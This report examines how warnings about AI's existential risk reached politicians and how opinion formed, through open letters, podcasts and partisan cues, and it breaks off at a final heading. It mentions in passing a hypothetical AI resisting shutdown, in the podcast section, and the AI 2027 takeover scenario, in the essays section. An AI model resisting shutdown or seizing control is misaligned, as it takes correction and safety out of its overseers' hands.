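National leaders repeated the shortest of the warnings most closely. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier to discuss AI's most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

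Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement. He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports that AI "poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that the government was looking at this "very carefully" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). The comparison plainly came from the statement. But on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, he had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Blewett, 2023, *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*). All three executives later signed it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak might have become concerned about extinction even if he had never seen the statement.

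British policy did not yet reflect this concern. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch". In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. On 13 September, von der Leyen read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She proposed an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, like the one that advises governments on climate change. She also promoted the AI Act, but the Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so the statement can't have caused it.

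The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Beforehand, organisers expected about 100 people from 28 countries and were drafting a call for more transparency and better safety testing, according to Fortune (2023). In the final declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They did not mention extinction or agree to a pause.

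### Did ChatGPT cause both the letters and the response?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. These products may have alarmed experts and politicians independently. If so, governments might have acted much as they did without any letters. The table shows whether officials cited a letter or essay when they acted, and what else may have prompted them.

| Official action in 2023 | Did officials cite a letter or essay? | Other likely influences |
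|---|---|---|
| European lawmakers call for new rules and a summit | Yes, the pause letter | Public access to powerful AI |
| Sunak responds to the risk of extinction | Yes, the one-sentence statement | Private meetings with AI executives |
| Britain announces the summit | No clear citation | Earlier talks with executives, and the rise of chatbots |
| Britain appoints Hogarth | No | His reports and business career |
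| Von der Leyen proposes an expert panel | Yes, the one-sentence statement | The speed of AI progress |

Even the officials who cited a letter usually gave other reasons too. The European lawmakers wrote that "widespread public access to powerful AI" and its rapid improvement had prompted them to reflect on their work. A citation also can't show whether the text changed a politician's mind, because politicians often quote experts to support decisions they have already made. *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) placed Sunak's announcement of the summit in the context of both the extinction statement and the rise of chatbots.

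ChatGPT probably explains why politicians turned to AI when they did. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter on AI in 2015, with Stephen Hawking among the signatories, but no comparable summit followed. ChatGPT is a weaker explanation for the language politicians used. Someone who tried it in early 2023 could easily have worried about cheating, false information or their job, but human extinction was a less obvious concern. Sunak and von der Leyen both used a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war that came from the statement. Most likely, ChatGPT put AI on the political agenda and the letters helped to frame it as a danger to everyone's survival. Nobody can test this directly, because no country had ChatGPT without the letters.

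### Essays that reached officials and markets in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills humanity. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Although he had read the scenario, Vance still discussed a pause in terms of a race with China, and the administration continued to promote faster AI development.

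Another essay had a more visible effect on financial markets. On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary memo from a future in which AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. The next day, shares in companies it named, including American Express and DoorDash, fell sharply, and financial journalists linked the fall to the essay. Investors lose money if they are wrong, so a fall in prices is in some ways better evidence of changed beliefs than a survey answer. But many investors were already nervous about AI's effect on software companies, and new American tariffs were also in the news. The essay was about job losses, so the market reaction shows nothing about belief in existential risk.

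### Are the warnings self-serving?

Some signatories of the extinction statement run companies that sell AI. Critics argue that such warnings make the products sound powerful and encourage rules that large companies can afford but small rivals can't. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, also applies the distraction argument to policymakers. Noel Sharkey, a retired professor of AI and robotics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no evidence of an existential threat, and that the real problems came from people who believed the hype and used inaccurate, prejudiced systems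 in policing and job interviews.

Altman's change of position is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's general support for regulation, which doesn't commit him to accepting any particular rule. It is weaker evidence that Altman never believed in the danger, since someone can think a technology is dangerous and still resist a rule that would slow down his own company. Executives also emphasize different things to different audiences. Hassabis briefed Sunak on whether AI was an existential threat, but presented it to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution, according to the New Statesman.

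The main reply to the critics is that many of the signatories had no AI company to protect. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Hinton had left Google to speak more freely, and Bengio was a university professor. Without the executives' names, the statement would still have had serious scientific support. Companies with dangerous products also usually play down the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades, so it is not obvious that talk of extinction is good for business.

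The pause letter is harder to explain as a plot by the leading companies, since it asked them to stop their most valuable work. But Elon Musk, who signed it, had founded his own AI company, xAI, that same month, and a pause would have given xAI time to catch up with OpenAI.

People have since made similar accusations against organisations that don't sell AI. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Open Philanthropy for funding groups that warn about AI (Fortune, 2025). The foundation replied that AI had enormous potential as well as "unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

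Readers may not always take into account the motives behind an op-ed or open letter. *When Do Sources Persuade* describes an experiment with op-eds attributed to an invented news outlet. The researchers made the outlet seem more credible to some readers than to others, and the difference in trust lasted for up to ten days. Higher credibility made the op-eds somewhat more persuasive on the more partisan topics, but not on a less political one. These mixed results did not concern AI, but if AI follows the same pattern, accusations of self-interest will weaken warnings about it more as the subject becomes more partisan.

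## Do podcasts change what listeners believe about AI?

Nobody appears to have measured whether podcast episodes about AI change what listeners believe. Research on politics suggests that people who follow an online personality for months can move towards that person's views. Most of the measured effects are small, though, and the most striking estimate, for Joe Rogan's podcast, seems too large to be explained by the amount of extra listening.

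### Hours with a familiar voice

A guest on a three-hour podcast has time to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off, answer the obvious objections and say what evidence would change their mind. A reporter with 800 words may have room only for the conclusion and a quotation from someone who disagrees. At about 150 words a minute, a three-hour interview is about 27,000 words long, compared with 405 words for the risk article that Palm and colleagues tested.

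Listeners also return to the same host week after week, and many come to feel that they know a host who has never met them. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *How social media creators shape mass politics* that such relationships make followers more likely to trust what a creator tells them and less likely to scrutinise it.

Podcast listeners often hear political talk on shows they chose for other reasons. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) compared Rogan's transcripts with those of nine American cable news programmes, and found political slant in 8.5 percent of passages from Rogan's show and in one-third to two-thirds of those from cable. Good Authority, a political science site, looked at six popular podcasts that interviewed Donald Trump in 2024 and found that most were entertainment shows with little politics.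 People who don't read articles about AI policy may therefore still hear a comedian discuss it for an hour on a podcast.

Audio does not seem inherently more persuasive than print. In *AI-Podcast Misinformation*, researchers gave some participants a misleading article about nanoparticles in sunscreen and others a misleading AI-generated podcast. Both increased participants' false beliefs by about the same amount. But participants had not spent years listening to the podcast's voices, so the experiment can't show how trust in a familiar host affects persuasion.

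People choose which podcasts they listen to, so simple comparisons between listeners and other people are unreliable. *What Podcaster Audiences Want From U.S. Democracy*, by Miljanich and Lall, uses a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 20,000 American adults, about 1,000 of whom named a podcaster or influencer as a top news source. Among Joe Rogan's listeners, 37 percent thought voting was a very effective way to influence government, compared with 51 percent of Republicans. Rogan may have made his listeners more sceptical of voting, or they may have been sceptical before they started listening.

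### Soft questions and complete arguments

Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT, hosts one of the most popular interview podcasts, with close to five million YouTube subscribers. His guests have included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. *The Idiot* (2025), a profile in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, mainly criticizes him for hardly ever challenging false statements. When Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, Fridman did object. Trump replied that she was a Marxist, Fridman said that her father was one (which was also false), and they moved on.

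Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, told CJR that Lex Fridman's podcast was "glorified PR". She thinks Fridman gets powerful guests by letting them present themselves as they wish, and that those guests bring him more listeners. His own rise fits that description. In 2019 he led a disputed study which found that drivers stayed attentive while using Tesla's Autopilot. Musk invited him to Tesla for an interview, and Fridman's audience grew from thousands to millions. CJR also worries that leaders have little reason to answer hard questions from other journalists when they can reach a larger audience without facing any.

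Podcast hosts who don't challenge guests' claims about AI could mislead listeners in either direction. An executive can say that the company has safety under control, or that superintelligence is two years away, without having to give evidence.

The main advantage of podcasts is that listeners can follow an argument from beginning to end. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used interviews from Fridman's show to reconstruct the optimistic and pessimistic cases on existential risk, jobs and human relationships. The researchers concluded that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, not moral values, which would be hard to learn from the one-line quotations in a news story. They did not assess whether the arguments were sound, and listeners may find that hard to judge themselves. Optimists and pessimists usually appear in separate episodes, perhaps months apart, so people who hear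 only one get a long, fluent case without the opposing one. A short news story that quotes both is much closer to competitive framing.

### Paying people to follow creators

The best experiment on online personalities took place during the 2024 American election campaign. Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five new creators, who belonged to one of three types:

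- Political creators covered news and politics from a progressive and often partisan position.
- Mostly apolitical creators covered subjects such as food, fashion and comedy, but occasionally made progressive videos about health, climate, democracy or the economy.
- Placebo creators avoided politics almost entirely.

A control group received no recommendations. Some participants in the other groups could earn $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator, and the main results concern them.

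The table shows how many standard deviations the two progressive groups moved in a liberal direction. A shift of 0.15 would move someone from the middle of 100 people, ranked from most conservative to most liberal, to about 56th place. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Comparison | Policy views, late October | Policy views, January | Donations, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly apolitical creators vs placebo | 0.15* | −0.01 | 0.19* |
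| Political creators vs placebo | 0.12* | 0.00 | 0.13* |
| Mostly apolitical creators vs control | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.21* |
| Political creators vs control | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15* |

Before the election, both progressive groups held more liberal views than the placebo group, but neither differed clearly from the control group. The placebo group had become about 0.10 standard deviations more conservative than the control group, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the first gap in the table and four-fifths of the second. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the extra time on social media exposed the placebo group to persuasive conservative content, though they found no change in the political mix of what people watched.

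The comparison with the placebo group isolates the effect of the creators' messages, since both groups had a reason to spend more time online. The comparison with the control group measures how following these creators changes a person's views overall, and it found little change. By January, the differences in policy views had disappeared in both comparisons.

The effect on donations lasted longer. In January, participants decided how to divide $100 among ten organisations, and the researchers carried out 50 of the decisions, chosen at random. In the control group, 61 percent gave to at least one liberal cause. The mostly apolitical creators raised that share by 13 percentage points and the political ones by 8. Real money was at stake, but people paid for months to watch progressive creators may have guessed which causes the researchers expected them to support.

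The experiment has other weaknesses. Each group that took the quizzes began with only about 360 people, so the estimates are imprecise, and the sample leaned Democratic. Some authors also managed the programme that paid the mostly apolitical creators to make policy videos, although those authors had no access to the data and the team registered its analysis in advance. Chmel and colleagues also cite a month-long experiment in which following creators did not change college students' attitudes.

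Its biggest limitation as evidence about podcasts is that the videos were usually one to five minutes long. Participants were also offered details of two creators who made longer programmes, usually podcasts or live shows, but only 39 percent asked for them and hardly anyone watched the programmes. The results therefore concern familiar personalities rather than long interviews. They also show how hard it is to get people to spend hours on a show they did not choose.

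The mostly apolitical creators made far fewer political videos than the political ones but had about as much effect, so each of their political videos probably persuaded more. Their followers also rated them as more trustworthy. If podcasts work the same way, a fitness host's single episode on AI risk might change more minds than a specialist's typical weekly episode. The host might also lose listeners. Chmel and colleagues describe a study by Kim and York (2025) in which loyal followers of Instagram influencers drifted away when the influencers suddenly began posting about the Israel–Hamas conflict.

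### Joe Rogan and young men's votes

Ash and colleagues studied Joe Rogan's long-form podcast but could not assign people to listen to it. Instead, they used his other job as a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts company. When the UFC holds an event in a city, local interest in Rogan rises, especially among young men. The researchers treated these events as accidental advertisements for his podcast and used voter records to see what happened at the next primary election.

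The researchers measured the gap between men and women aged 19 to 28 in how often they voted in Republican rather than Democratic primaries. They compared the change in that gap before and after UFC events with the change among older voters, and with places that had no event. They needed these comparisons because the UFC may choose cities that are already changing politically, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead.

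Rogan's own politics had changed in the meantime. He favoured Bernie Sanders in 2016 and 2020 and Trump in 2024. If listeners follow him, the effect of a UFC event should have changed direction too, and it did:

- In the Trump primaries, an event widened the gap by about 2.5 percentage points, with young men moving towards the Republicans.
- In the Sanders primaries, an event narrowed it by about 1.5 points.
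- Across all elections together, the effect was close to zero.

Boxing matches and NASCAR races had no such effect, and neither did UFC events held after the election. The effects were also strongest near the venue. These checks make it less likely that the effects reflect an existing trend.

The most obvious objection is that Trump has close ties to the UFC and often attends its events, which could win him votes without a podcast. Ash and colleagues reply that this can't explain why earlier events helped Sanders. That is a good answer for the Sanders result, but some of the 2.5 points in 2024 could still have come from Trump's ties to the sport.

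The amount of extra listening is a more serious problem. The researchers had digital tracking data from 2022 onwards. In the 150 days after an event, the chance that a young man watched or listened to Rogan on a given day rose by about 0.48 percentage points relative to the comparison groups. Over the whole period, that comes to:

0.0048 × 150 ≈ 0.7 extra days of Rogan per young man

Less than one extra day of listening seems too little to shift voting by 2.5 points. The extra listening may have been concentrated in a few people, but if 4 percent of young men accounted for all of it, at 18 days each, more than six in ten of those men would have had to switch from one party's primary to the other's. The true increase in exposure may have been larger, since the tracking covered YouTube and Spotify and would have missed clips on other platforms, but the direction of these effects is still more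 believable than their size.

The data have two other limitations. For 2016 and 2020, the only evidence that events raised interest in Rogan is Google search data, which is not broken down by age or sex. The voting measure includes only people who voted in either party's primary, so it can change because different young men turned out, even if nobody changed his mind.

A broader analysis, *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026), combines two surveys with the content of 36,659 episodes from leading American podcasts in 2024. It found that men and women heard different political messages because they preferred different kinds of entertainment, not because they had sought out different politics. Podcasts seemed to account for only a small part of the widening gap between young men's and young women's votes, though the evidence is correlational and the true effect could be larger or smaller.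 This does not contradict Ash and colleagues, because one host could influence his own audience considerably and still account for little of a national trend.

### Guests who cross political lines

Podcast guests can carry an argument to audiences the original host would not reach. DeMets and Saveski (2026), in *The Cross-Partisan Voices of Podcasts and Their Social Media Ties*, tracked about 5,000 people who appeared on popular political podcasts over 13 months and transcribed more than 10,000 episodes. Except on liberal shows, hosts and guests interacted with a more politically varied set of people on podcasts than they followed on X. DeMets and Spiro (2025), in *Podcasts in the Periphery*, found that shows with politically mixed guests were especially important in helping people move between liberal and conservative podcasts.

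This is encouraging for someone who wants to warn both parties about AI, but DeMets and Saveski also found that when guests who regularly crossed political lines did so, they discussed a narrower range of topics than other guests. A researcher who talks about both extinction and racial bias on a liberal show might discuss only one of them on a conservative show, so the two audiences would learn about different dangers. Neither paper is specifically about AI, and neither measures what listeners believed afterwards.

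### How podcasts with different outlooks discuss AI

Dollman (2025), in *AI Talk as a Fraction of Podcast Discourse*, tracked how much time four podcasts gave to AI. The share of AI episodes grew on the 80,000 Hours podcast, whose producers were deliberately focusing on the subject. *The Ezra Klein Show* had so few AI episodes that Dollman counted them individually instead of calculating percentages. These figures measure attention to AI (agenda-setting), not how the hosts framed it.

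A May 2025 episode of *All-In*, a right-leaning podcast about technology, business and politics, gives some idea of the framing. It was titled "AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns". "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. In Entman's terms, the title presents the people who warn about AI as part of the problem.

One of the hosts, the investor David Sacks, was by then also making policy. Dollman noted in April 2025 that Sacks was President Trump's "AI and Crypto Czar", and he was still advising Trump on AI that November. Longtime listeners could therefore hear the administration's position on AI directly from a host they felt they knew, rather than through a reporter. If one of them came to oppose regulation, it would be hard to tell whether the reason was trust in Sacks or loyalty to Trump.

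Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, has more often asked whether governments are ready. He interviewed Altman in 2021, before ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei in 2024. In March 2025 he spoke to Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The title presents AGI as nearly certain. A listener could come away more worried about governments being unprepared than about the technology itself.

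Dwarkesh Patel's podcast is more technical, and he often treats danger as dependent on how AI systems learn and how quickly they improve. In April 2023 he released a roughly four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, titled "Why AI Will Kill Us", in which Patel disputed many of Yudkowsky's arguments. In October 2025 he interviewed the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy under the title "AGI is still a decade away". Patel's questioning of Yudkowsky shows that a long interview can be tough. But a host needs a good deal of technical knowledge to challenge such guests, and listeners need some to judge whose arguments are stronger.

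A few episodes can't establish how a show usually treats AI. Guests also disagree, so a regular listener to Klein or Patel will have heard several incompatible forecasts. Titles may exaggerate, since hosts write them to attract an audience.

### What an experiment on AI episodes would look like

Researchers could test an AI episode with methods they have already used elsewhere. They would recruit regular listeners to a popular show that rarely covers AI, and persuade its host to record an interview with a scientist who fears losing control of it. They would then randomly assign each listener to one of four groups:

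1. The first hears the interview.
2. The second hears a version in which the host challenges the scientist's main claims.
3. The third reads an article that makes the same arguments.
4. The fourth hears the same host discuss an unrelated subject.

Comparing the first and fourth groups would measure the episode's effect. The second group would show whether tougher questions make listeners more or less convinced, and the third would show whether the interview has a larger effect than print. The researchers could repeat the experiment with people who had never heard the show to find out how much a familiar host matters.

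Everyone would answer the same questions before the episode, just after it and a month later. Separate questions should measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, how much they worry about it, how salient AI is to them and whether they support a particular law. The researchers could also offer participants a chance to write to a legislator, to see whether anyone acts. Asking participants in advance whether they would have chosen the AI episode would show whether it persuades the people likely to play it.

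Such a study would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

A study would need about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is slightly smaller than the effect Chmel and colleagues found relative to their placebo group. If only half of the people assigned to a three-hour episode listened to it, the average effect would fall to 0.05 standard deviations, and the study would need about 6,300 people per group.

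## Are party cues dividing opinion on AI risk?

Americans' views of AI are becoming more partisan, but unevenly. Between 2023 and 2026, Democrats went from less worried than Republicans to more worried, yet in 2026 majorities in both parties still wanted more regulation. The timing suggests that voters respond to who holds power and perhaps to what their leaders say. The most direct test would be an experiment that attaches party endorsements to an AI policy and measures how opinion of it changes, but nobody appears to have published one.

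### How an issue becomes partisan

When an issue is new, voters can't tell which position is their party's. They learn this once party leaders take sides, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the issue, such as a quarrel with a company. Friendly outlets repeat the leaders' arguments and present the opposing view as the other party's. If Zaller's model is right, voters who follow politics closely are the first to split along party lines.

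Cues from party elites may have divided American opinion on vaccines. Partisan differences in attitudes to vaccines grew substantially during the 2010s, according to *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), but researchers still disagree about whether these cues or differences in how partisans process information caused the split.

Experiments on other subjects show that party cues can change opinion. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied what participants read about the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Cues seem weaker in real news, where they compete with other information. When researchers removed the party cues from 70 news articles, readers' opinions usually changed only modestly.

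*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested what weakens party cues. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people relied less on their party when they had clear information about the policy, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Few voters could say what an AI licensing law would contain, so party cues on AI could be powerful once leaders start sending them consistently.

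### The parties change places

In Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2023, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The gap then began to disappear. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated daily survey in which Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The paper suggests that partisans may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government. President Trump had not yet taken office, so the change can't have been a reaction to his new administration's actions.

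For a time, Democrats and Republicans appeared to hold similar views on AI. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel interviewed between 2023 and 2025. People rated AI scientists worst, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. But political ideology and media habits predicted these ratings much less well than they did ratings of the other two groups. AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet", Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*. The study was about trust in scientists, however, so people may still have been divided over AI laws.

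By June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI, according to the Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). However, 54 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, according to The Washington Times (2026). In September 2026, Pew reported that 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

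Overall concern was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, but Republicans went from being about 15 points more concerned than Democrats to 7 points less concerned. If the parties are roughly equal in size, concern must have fallen by about 10 points among Republicans and risen by about as much among Democrats.

Not every question produces the same gap:

| Survey | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
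| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Pew, reported September 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |

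The gaps in the last two rows (24 and 7 points) probably differ partly because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked how serious the risks were, while Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement. A Republican who thinks the risks are moderate but sees little to be excited about would count as unworried in YouGov's poll and worried in Pew's.

### Liking a company and wanting it regulated

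Opinions of AI companies have split by party faster than opinions of regulation. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of 100 highly visible companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, The Washington Times reported. Nvidia, Meta and X also had growing gaps, with higher scores among Republicans. Axios (2026) suggested that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. In the same poll, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

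Anthropic, which the poll included for the first time in 2026, had a partisan gap of only 1 point. That is surprising, because earlier in the year Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to let the government use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. If Republican voters had followed his cue, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. Perhaps few of them noticed, or the quarrel may have cancelled out the Republican lean that other AI companies acquired. The poll can't show which, because it has no earlier score for Anthropic.

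When people rate an AI company, they may think about its executives, donations and disputes with the president. A question about reviewing AI models before release usually names no company or politician, so it gives partisans less to react to. People can also like an AI company and still want the government to review its models. The AI Policy Institute's poll, which the Star-Telegram describes in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, found that independents were no more supportive of a formal review than Republicans.

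Support for regulation also persisted despite White House opposition. In August 2025, soon after the administration published a plan opposing AI regulation, the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals then before Congress. Participants had first heard arguments, including one that regulation might harm innovation, which many found convincing. Tappin and Mckay's results suggest that such detailed information would have weakened any party cues.

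The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was 24 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Some of those Democrats may have been criticising Trump as much as asking for a law. The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration, but it shows how sharply opinions divide when a question mentions party leaders.

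In February 2026, Democrats were also more sceptical than Republicans of the current government's ability to regulate AI well, a change from earlier surveys, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Many Democrats therefore want more AI regulation but don't trust the government to provide it.

Linking an AI product to the other party can change how people respond to it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control works well. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The most forceful version of this message also showed Sam Altman with Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever was from the opposing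 party.

ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning. Among those who saw the forceful warning, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Participants who saw that warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. General trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly among those who saw the forceful warning, so a dispute over one company's politics may affect opinions of AI more widely.

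### Why parties left AI alone

American and European parties said little about AI in their platforms and social media posts until at least late 2024, even though many voters were worried about it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why with a preregistered experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

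Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic statement, warned of job losses and worse working conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

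Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. The share willing to sign a petition was about 3 points lower among people who read the optimistic or balanced statement.

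The statements also brought people's views closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who had been positive about AI, and the optimistic one on people who had been negative. Battiston and colleagues conclude that AI is unattractive to parties looking for an issue that divides voters and gets their own supporters to act. Politicians may also be reluctant to commit to a position while AI's effects on jobs are so uncertain.

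This explanation works better for optimistic politicians than for pessimistic ones. The experiment suggests that someone who warns about job losses can raise demand for action without the same fall in willingness to sign a petition. Petition signing is also a limited measure of political engagement, since only about 3 percent of participants signed one and politicians may care more about votes.

The bigger limitation for party cues is that the invented politician had no party, so readers had no partisan reason to reject the statement and could be persuaded by the side they had not already considered. If the same warning had come from Trump or Harris, the people whose views were furthest from it might have resisted it instead of moving towards it. The experiment shows that arguments about AI and jobs do not automatically polarise people, but not what happens when parties adopt those arguments.

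### Four triggers in state legislatures

Party conflict can start in a legislature before most voters hear about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied how American states handled AI from 2019 to 2022, when nearly 150 bills were still fairly nonpartisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found four things that can trigger a partisan split: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of.

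| Trigger | Less likely to divide the parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | AI is a new problem | AI makes an old dispute worse, such as the one over race and policing |
| Policy tool | A task force to study AI | Sweeping regulation, or a tax on robots |
| Participants | Academics whom both parties trust | Civil rights groups or technology executives |
| Policy area | Planning for natural disasters | Consumer protection |

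Supporters of a bill can use these triggers to their advantage. One method, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping", is to attach an issue to whichever policy area offers the best chance of agreement. For example, a legislator worried about biased algorithms might write a narrow bill on insurance pricing instead of a civil rights bill. This was easier when AI did not clearly belong to any policy area. Jacobson and colleagues argue that bipartisan opportunities have since narrowed as AI became tied to issues the parties already owned, lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it.

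The case studies support the early part of this account better than the later part. They cover only laws that passed, so they can't show whether the same triggers caused other bills to fail. The survey is also small, with roughly 65 legislators from each party, so a difference between the parties would need to be about 17 points to stand out clearly from chance. Only about 2 percent of the 7,355 legislators emailed took part. They answered before ChatGPT existed and may think differently now.

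Existential risk does not fit neatly into either column of the table. Neither party has a long-standing position on losing control of machines, so the problem should be less divisive than algorithmic bias, which left- and right-leaning outlets already cover by focusing on different victims. The usual remedies are more likely to divide the parties. Government licensing of the largest AI models, for example, would require a powerful regulator, and the parties have argued about powerful regulators for decades.

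### What happens when candidates take sides

The closest thing to a party-endorsement experiment on AI comes from Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI. Each person considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate who had one of three positions, and said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate:

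- AI companies should be legally liable for harms to children.
- States should have less freedom to regulate AI.
- Power plants for AI data centres should get faster permits.

Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who supported liability, including candidates from their own party. Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state regulation, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly inclined to vote against candidates who supported such limits. Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports of how they would change their vote deserve some scepticism.

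The experiment shows how a position on AI affects a candidate's appeal, whereas a test of party cues would show how a candidate's party affects support for the position. Toscano and Stone came close to such a test elsewhere in the survey, when they asked people to judge quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against "the working man", and 35 percent agreed with David Sacks that the country should remove red tape to help its AI companies win. If Toscano and Stone had named the speakers to a random half of participants, the difference in agreement between the halves would have measured the effect of the cue.

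Those quotations also show why Republican voters may not have moved further. Hawley and Sacks are both prominent on the right but want nearly opposite things, and Republican leaders twice failed to get limits on state regulation through Congress. A Republican who looks to the party for guidance on AI can find support for either position. Zaller's model predicts a sharp partisan division only when the leaders within each party mostly agree.

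### Cues or existing beliefs?

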